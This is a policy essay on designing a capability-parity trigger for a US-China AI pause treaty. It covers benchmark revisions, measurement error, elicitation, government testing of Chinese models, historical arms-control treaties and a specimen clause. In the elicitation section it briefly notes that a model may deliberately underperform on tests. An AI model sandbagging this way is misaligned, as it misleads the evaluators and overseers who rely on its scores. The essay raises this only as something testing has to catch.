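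Even if the forecast is correct, a rival that improves at exactly r points a year never gets any closer to the threshold, however capable its models become. Drafters could cap T at a score chosen for safety reasons, and the trigger would stay fixed once T reached the cap. To set the cap, they would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

Governments could also let a technical body change the number, or even the test, whenever it became outdated. This is the most flexible remedy, but a recent revision of a commercial index shows why a rival might refuse it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot announced the model in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed the model fourth, with 55 points.

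At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, realistic software and science tasks, and more private tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 47 points and ranked twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra level with a model that scored 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro had gone from slightly ahead of Astra to ten points behind. A trigger that required a Chinese model to match Astra would have been met and, within weeks, no longer met, though neither model had changed.

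祁, who works in the AI industry, thinks the revision was reasonable and may have exposed a gap that the older tests missed. If so, keeping the old version would have triggered a pause based on a false result. But a government whose model had just dropped eight places would struggle to trust the people who rewrote the test. The treaty could require the body to publish results under both versions for several months before switching, and to get votes from members appointed by each side, though both rules would slow down revisions.

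### Which distance matters

All these methods keep a capability threshold current, but closeness in capability may not decide who is ahead. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and that this lead of several years matters more than its lead of a few months in research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart similarly report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

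More compute lets a developer run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. American companies could therefore use some of their lead for safety and still match China's research speed with a fraction of their compute.

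The remaining compute could run AI systems throughout the economy and the military. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, 17 times as much. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including export controls breaking down and China pooling its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

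If Parrack is right, the United States would lose less from a pause at equal capability than the short research lead suggests, because it could run about nine times as many copies of its models as China could. China might find the pause unattractive for the same reason.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Their argument counts against any gap trigger with a positive threshold. For example, a pause that started at a gap of five points and stopped both sides at once would hold China about four months behind for as long as it lasted.

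Governments could avoid that by stopping in sequence. American developers would stop on the day of signing, and Chinese developers would stop when they reached the same level. On the September figures, catching up would take 4.4 months at the frontier's usual pace, but the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. The United States would have to deliberately give up its research lead. Parrack's argument implies that it could tolerate the loss, but China would still be second in compute, so Salib's objection might still apply unless the deal also covered chips.

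## Measurement error and disputes over a rival's true level

Two governments can agree on a measure and a threshold, keep both up to date, and still disagree about whether a rival has reached the threshold. Some of the disagreement comes from random error, since any set of questions happens to suit some models better than others. Some comes from elicitation, because a more thorough tester usually gets a higher score from the same model. The hardest disputes concern models that nobody outside the developer can test.

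### How often a gap trigger would misfire

In Epoch AI's data for December 2025, the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.54 to 158.38, and the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 141.39 to 146.74. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side. The standard errors are therefore about 2.08 and 1.63 points. If the two errors are also independent, the standard error of the gap between the models is

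√(2.08² + 1.63²) ≈ 2.6 points

Suppose a pause begins when the measured gap is 5 points or less. If the true gap is 7, the measurement will be at least 2 points too low about 22% of the time, and the pause will begin when it shouldn't. If the true gap is 4, the pause should begin, but about 35% of the time the measurement will be more than 1 point too high and prevent it.

A second measurement can help, depending on how the parties combine the two.

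| Rule | False alarm when the true gap is 7 | Miss when the true gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 22% | 35% |
| Two measurements, both at 5 or less | 5% | 58% |
| Two measurements, at least one at 5 or less | 40% | 12% |
| Average of two measurements at 5 or less | 14% | 30% |

Requiring both measurements to agree cuts false alarms to 5%, because two errors of that size must occur in a row. It also raises misses to 58%, because either measurement can now block the pause. Averaging the two measurements reduces both kinds of mistake, but only modestly. Keeping a single measurement and lowering the trigger to about 2.7 points would also cut false alarms to 5%, but it would miss a true gap of 4 points about 69% of the time.

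Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely, because one mistaken reading is enough to trigger a pause. If the true gap stayed at 7 and testers measured it every month for six months, with independent errors each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 78%.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two measurements have independent errors. If the second reuses the same benchmarks, it repeats many of the first's errors. If half of the error variance is common to both, averaging them lowers false alarms only from 22% to 19%. Epoch's intervals are also lopsided. Gemini 3 Pro's interval extends 2.45 points below its estimate of 153.99 and 4.39 above it, while DeepSeek's extends further below its estimate than above. If these intervals are taken at face value, false alarms are somewhat more common, and misses somewhat rarer, than the calculation using a normal distribution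 suggests.

The errors are about the size expected from Epoch's revisions. Epoch's later estimate of the gap between these two models was 2.8 points smaller than its first, a change of roughly one standard error.

### Disputes over elicitation

The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a small example of how elicitation affects scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt.

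GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on one of those tests, from a Princeton competition. A fall to 90.5% would cut its odds of a correct answer from about 21 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. CAISI's capability scale counts a tenfold change in odds as 400 points, so the fall equals about 140 points. By CAISI's figures from May, the American frontier had gained roughly 460 points in eight months. Three lines of instructions could therefore shift the result on one test by more than two months of frontier progress, though the shift across a full set of tests would be much smaller.

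*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using the same prompting techniques on every model in a comparison and repeating runs with varied prompts. It also advises testers to check whether a model scored low because it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. Refusals are a practical problem in hacking tests. CAISI ran American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. A tester with only public access to a rival's closed model might record its refusals as failures.

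The parties also have to decide whether the average attempt or the best one counts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports ten attempts by the Chinese company Moonshot's model at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack once. It would therefore meet a treaty threshold that required a model to complete the attack at least once, but probably not one that required success in half of all attempts. The second result is uncertain because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

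High scores are better evidence than low ones because success on a test that is new to the model is harder to fake than failure. A low score may only mean that the tester, the developer or the model didn't try hard enough. A treaty could therefore use the highest score that any party obtains and another party reproduces. But if two testers each measure the rival and only the higher score counts, errors that inflate scores are more likely to affect the result, and false alarms become more common, as in the third row of the table above.

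### Open weights and unreleased models

A tester can repeat a disputed run of an open-weight model on any suitable hardware without asking the developer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it rented. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure it had set the model up properly.

But anyone can also improve an open-weight model after release, so its first-day score is a minimum. Further training can raise that score substantially. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that Z.ai credits the whole improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, more than double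 GLM-5.2's score.

Z.ai did this work with its own staff and computers, but in principle another company with enough computing power could have started from the public weights. The parties to a treaty would need to decide whose progress that counts as. If an American start-up improved a Chinese model until it matched the frontier, China would have access to a model at parity, though no Chinese developer had built one.

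Outsiders may have nothing to test when a model is unreleased. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks for safety work. British and American testers also evaluated Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability had a wider uncertainty interval because it came from a single benchmark.

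Those delays were short and public, but a developer could keep a finished model internal for months, for safety, for commercial advantage or to conceal its progress. If a rival holds its models back three months longer than the leader does, and both improve by 14 index points a year, the public gap overstates the true one by 3.5 points. With a 5-point trigger, the two sides could then be only 1.5 points apart before the trigger fired. If both sides hold their models back for the same time, the error roughly cancels out, but neither side can check how long the other is waiting.

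Testing may also get harder if Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, mentions reports that Beijing has considered doing so.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but said it was still behind the leading American models.

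CAISI (2026) published its most detailed estimate of the lag in May, after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, controlled the software tools and the amount of text that each model could process, and combined the scores using a simpler method related to Epoch's. It rated DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the model looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only two months old.

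| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, partly private) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

Random error can't explain the difference between two months and eight. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each with a 95% interval of less than 30 points either way. The dispute is about which tests to count. DeepSeek V4 kept up on well-known public tests but fell well behind on the two private ones, which developers were least likely to have trained on. This supports the suspicion that DeepSeek tunes its models to familiar benchmarks, though the private tests may also be harder or measure different skills.

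Other Chinese developers also do well on tests they select. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the British and American testers found Kimi K3 significantly behind the best American models at hacking.

CAISI's choices are open to challenge. It weights the five fields equally but gave DeepSeek V4 only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so those two results strongly affect the model's score. DeepSeek V4 trailed badly on both tests, and CAISI estimated the hacking result from a subset of the tasks. Chinese researchers also cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

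CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag of six months, judging GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall lag may look shorter partly because CAISI left out the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek had done badly. Britain's AISI independently put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

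Official testers don't always get the same score for the same model. CAISI's assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint study of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24%. Different software or scoring could account for the gap, and neither figure changes the ranking, but a threshold of 22% would fall between them.

The most recent results concern GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September CAISI called the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai. The House committees concluded in November that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. That conclusion relied partly on Anthropic's tests and covers only hacking, so it doesn't establish that China has come equally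 close overall.

The harshest criticism of the programme concerns its speed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The writer recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then withheld the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took less time, but it was still dated 8 July and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, a month after the model came out. The joint study of Kimi K3 took a week.

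The former official thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, and wants permanent joint assessments with allies so that Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss as protectionism. British participation probably helps persuade third countries, but it is unlikely to satisfy China, which would still have no part in choosing or running the tests.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

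The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over a measurement of this kind. In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons. Both governments later said they would observe the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

Each side could detect the other's large explosions from thousands of kilometres away. The difficulty was converting the size of the seismic signal into a yield. Seismologists use formulas of the form

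m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude of the signal, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock. Hot rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the colder, older rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Typical later estimates were a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then produce a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons.

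American officials knew they had to correct for the geology, but experts disagreed about how much. The Reagan administration said some Soviet tests had likely exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the signals were consistent with it. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its yield estimates for large Soviet tests by about a fifth. Critics suspected that the administration was using doubts about verification to put off a total test ban, which it opposed.

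Under the treaty, the two sides were to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have helped settle the argument. But they were to do so only on ratification, which the argument was delaying.

The United States and the Soviet Union resolved the dispute over test yields by measuring explosions together. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and determined the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Both sides also recorded the seismic signals, so they could compare them with a yield measured on site. In June 1990 the governments signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that allowed such measurements for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force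 that December.

The comparison with AI holds best for elicitation and the choice of tests. American seismologists could have measured a hundred Soviet explosions and still got the yields wrong, because the same mistaken correction would have affected every result. Similarly, running a badly chosen benchmark more times doesn't remove its error. Joint calibration could help here too. Before their governments sign anything, American and Chinese testers could each run the same open-weight models, some from each country, and find out why their scores differed. This would expose no secrets, just as the cable measured the yield without revealing the bomb's design.

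The negotiators also allowed for error by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. Parties to a pause could similarly treat a first finding of parity as a reason to measure again, though they would then miss more cases of real parity.

But a large explosion shakes the ground on other continents whether or not the tester cooperates, and an unreleased model produces no comparable signal. The Americans argued about the size of Soviet tests they knew had taken place, but they might not know that a secret model exists.

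Yield is also fixed once the explosion is over, whereas a model's measured ability can rise when someone finds a better prompt or trains it further. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk would not have changed in ten years, so one good calibration could stay valid for a long time, but a calibration of AI tests might be out of date after the next change in training methods.

The superpowers could also tolerate a long dispute. Both said they were keeping to the limit while they argued, and 16 years passed between the treaty's signature and its entry into force. But AI developers disputing parity would presumably keep training, and an eight-month disagreement could use up the whole American lead.

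## Writing the trigger so that it binds

Drafters can't prevent every dispute over a rival's true capability level, but they can decide in advance who has to prove what and what happens during a dispute.

### Rules and standards

A legal condition can be a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance that 60 breaks the limit, but only a court can tell them, afterwards, whether 50 was reasonable on an icy road. A pause that begins when a Chinese model scores 170 on a frozen index depends on a rule, while one that begins when Chinese capabilities become "comparable" to American ones depends on a standard.

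People can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a cruiser counted as light if its guns measured no more than 6.1 inches. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns on mountings that could take 8-inch ones. It swapped the guns after the treaty expired. A developer could similarly release a model two points below a threshold and train it further a month later.

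A standard might catch that trick, because a panel could consider what the model was about to become. But the developer would reply that it had not crossed any threshold, and the panel would have no number to cite.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often. This reasoning favours a standard for a parity trigger, which might apply only once. But courts make standards workable by deciding many similar cases, and a parity panel would have no earlier cases to follow. That is a good reason to settle as much as possible by rule before anyone knows who will benefit.

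### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the companies dealt with the question of who would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI very loosely. In 2023 OpenAI said that its board would decide, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by applying a standard it had written itself.

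The companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition that year. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a dollar figure, someone would still have had to make a forecast, because the test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits. Profit is also a poor measure of capability, since OpenAI could earn $100 billion from advertising, or build AGI and lose money on it.

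In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 in either case. Because of these fixed dates, less depended on the panel's decision.

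With the panel in place, OpenAI no longer had the final word on whether it had built AGI. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the companies published no definition, standard of proof or deadline for the panel to use. Elsewhere in the agreement, they relied on a rule that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds.

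The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read those words as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft emphasised that the new terms were more predictable.

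The change came just in time to avoid a dispute. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it marked the start of the "AGI era". Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft's revenue share would have depended on whether OpenAI formally declared that it had reached AGI, and then on the decision of an untested panel.

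Two companies with a shared financial interest and access to the same courts chose dates over a capability trigger. They could do so because they were dividing money, which can be done by date. Governments that want a pause to depend on capability can't replace the trigger with dates without defeating its purpose, but they can use dates to limit how long any one dispute lasts.

### The naval limits of 1936

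Britain, France and the United States signed a new London Naval Treaty in March 1936, two months after Japan walked out of the negotiations. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the text, which contains release clauses for guns and tonnage. These clauses loosened limits instead of starting a pause, but their drafters also had to decide how signatories would establish what an outsider had done.

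Article 4 of the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches. If any party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 failed to agree to that limit by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Nobody had to inspect a shipyard or hold a vote, because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed, and silence had the same effect as refusal. Britain planned to ask Tokyo for assurances that would save the lower limit, according to a telegram in the State Department's records, but Japan gave none and the limit rose.

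The gun clause was about as clear as a trigger can be, but complying early put Britain at a disadvantage. Britain had laid down two battleships with 14-inch guns under its 1936 programme, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. A leader that slows AI development before its rival has agreed to anything takes a similar risk.

The tonnage clause, Article 25, applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits, such as a battleship above 35,000 tons. Each signatory could then depart from the limits as far as "he considers such departures necessary" for national security. The drafters made the threshold precise, even defining a ton (2,240 pounds) and a month (thirty days), but left the size of the response to each government's judgment. Before departing, a government had to give the others its reasons, consult them on keeping the departure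 small, and wait three months.

### Japan's refusal in 1938

Article 25 depended on a fact that Japan could hide. By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized battleships, and a British member of parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons. On 5 February the British, French and American ambassadors delivered notes in Tokyo. Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938) quotes the British note, which gave Japan until 20 February to reply. If Japan didn't provide the requested information and assurances, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was exceeding the limits.

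Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates, records the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, explaining that only explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded would be enough. This moved the burden of proof to Japan, but Japan had not signed the treaty and so had no duty to answer. On 12 February it refused to give the information or to discuss future limits, as Eden told parliament two days later (Hansard, 1938).

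The treaty did not allow anyone to treat a refusal as proof. In March, a telegram in the State Department's records said that using Article 25 was open to "serious objection", because there was no "completely convincing evidence" that an outsider had authorised or built such a ship. Another telegram in the same records proposed that the governments get round this by saying that Japan's refusal left "no alternative" but to accept the reports. In effect, American officials were drafting a default rule that the treaty lacked, after the need for it had already arisen.

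The United States had given formal notice by 1 April, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, while France said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. On 30 June, when the three months ended, the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower limit and said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard.

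The governments had guessed correctly that Japan was exceeding the limits, but not by how much. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The signatories' new maximum was 45,000 tons and 16 inches. A rival's refusal to disclose may justify a finding that it has crossed a line, but it doesn't show how far.

The whole process took 145 days from the first notes. That delay was tolerable when a battleship took about four years to build, but it is longer than the low estimate of the American lead in AI.

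### What each instrument can bind

The same trigger would have quite different force in a company policy and in a treaty.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, by its own choice | Mostly the company | The company |
| SB 53 | Large developers that California law covers | California's attorney general | The legislature, though each company can amend its own framework |
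| Contract between laboratories | The companies that sign | Courts, if antitrust law allows the contract | The signatories together |
| White House Accord | Nobody legally | Nobody | The signatories |
| Treaty | Governments that join | Other governments | The parties |

California's SB 53 gives company policies some legal weight. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that put a parity trigger into its framework would therefore risk a lawsuit if it ignored the trigger. The state could easily show that the company had kept training after a Chinese model scored 170, but would struggle to show that it had misjudged whether its lead was "significant".

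A company that regretted the trigger could remove it before it applied. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The duty also probably doesn't cover promises outside the framework, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

If laboratories signed a contract to stop when a rival reached parity, they would be agreeing to restrict output, which American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to do. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

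Constantin describes limits that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on, which might conflict with the same law unless the government approved or ordered them. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already offers companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Contracts between competitors are also hard to conclude. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies abandoned a mutual testing deal after reaching the contracts stage.

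President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has the government's backing, but Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that for now it creates no legally binding rules. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left room for later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

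Even a binding American law would be an odd place for a parity trigger, because it would stop only American developers, just when a Chinese developer had caught up. Few legislators would vote for that, so the trigger needs a treaty.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement with compute thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI much smarter than humans. The agreement would ban training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Runs below that but above a "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the parties could change both thresholds.

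Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could have matched R1 while staying within the Strict Threshold by about April 2026, 15 months after R1's release. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

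They would not wait for a rival to catch up, because they think nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. But their caps would be useful in a parity trigger too, since the caps specify exactly what developers must stop doing. For enforcement, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions and allow countries to go further. They also warn that a deal between only the United States and China might last just a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

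### A specimen clause

The clause below is written for a treaty between the United States and China. Its compute caps come from Scher and colleagues, and its other numbers are illustrative.

1. Measure. The parties score models on a frozen index of tests on which GPT-6 Astra scored between 20% and 80% at signing.
2. Threshold. The trigger applies when a model from any developer under Chinese jurisdiction scores at least as high as Astra. This includes any later version, whoever trains it.
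3. Certifier. A panel of seven decides by four votes. Each government appoints three members, and the treaty names the chair.
4. Evidence. The panel uses the highest score that a second team of testers can reproduce. Testers run published weights on their own machines and unreleased models on the developer's premises. Either government may request tests of the other side's best model four times a year without giving reasons.
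5. Deadline. A developer that announces a model at Astra's level, or receives a request, must give testers access within 14 days. The panel decides within 30 days of the release, announcement or request.
6. Default. If the developer refuses access or misses its deadline, the panel must find that it has reached the threshold. If the panel misses its own deadline, the highest reproduced score decides.
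7. Start of the pause. After a finding, no developer in either country may begin a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Thirty days later, developers must stop any such runs already under way, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. After a default finding, Chinese developers stop first, and these duties bind American developers only once inspectors have confirmed it.

The threshold is an existing model, so nobody has to measure the leader again. Testing on the developer's premises has a precedent. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, and cooling-off periods for assessors with conflicts of interest.

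### Three situations

Suppose Moonshot publishes the weights of a model that beats Astra by four points. American and Chinese testers download it and check each other's results, the panel decides by day 30, and large training runs stop by day 60. The frontier would gain about two points by then at its recent pace. Counting the highest reproduced score keeps Chinese testers from blocking the pause with a careless run, but it also makes false alarms more likely, as the misfire calculation suggested.

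This is the easiest case for the clause, but because the weights remain public, a company in a country outside the treaty could keep improving the model while American and Chinese developers were paused. The words "whoever trains it" close the loophole that Japan used with the Mogami class, but they also let an American start-up trigger the pause by improving a Chinese model.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory announces that an unreleased model has beaten Astra, and allows no tests. After 14 days the panel must find that the laboratory has reached the threshold. American officials don't need the convincing evidence that their predecessors lacked in March 1938, because the treaty makes the refusal sufficient. They also don't need to know the model's true level, because the compute caps are the same whether it is slightly or far better than Astra.

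Japan's refusal freed its rivals to build larger ships. A refusal under this clause would instead restrain the leader, so a laboratory a year behind might bluff. The order of stopping in item 7 discourages this, because a bluff would halt Chinese developers before any American one. If Beijing kept inspectors out, American developers would be free to continue. A laboratory that had only exaggerated for publicity would probably face strong pressure from its own government to allow the tests.

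The clause works less well when the rival stays silent. The American government can request a test without revealing what its spies have found, but the laboratory might present last year's model as its best. Inspectors would need access to staff and computer logs to detect this, which the clause as written does not give them.

Suppose American developers stop in December 2026 with the best public model at 174 on Epoch's index, while Chinese developers continue. If the Chinese frontier rises by 14 points a year from Kimi K3's 157 in July, it will reach Astra's 169 around May 2027. The specimen clause would apply at that point whether or not the Americans had stopped, whereas the American slowdown could itself set off a gap trigger.

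The signatories of the 1936 treaty guarded against a similar problem in Article 26. A government could change its building programme if circumstances changed, but another signatory's construction within the treaty's limits did not count as a change. The specimen clause likewise excludes anything the leader does within its rights.

A slowdown might still delay the trigger, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. It would also reduce the American lead at the start of the pause. If American developers had kept going at 14 points a year, they would be at about 181 in May, and the pause would hold China 12 points behind, or about ten months at that pace. If they had stopped at 174, the gap would be five points, or about four months. China would still be in second place, but it would have less reason to reject the clause.
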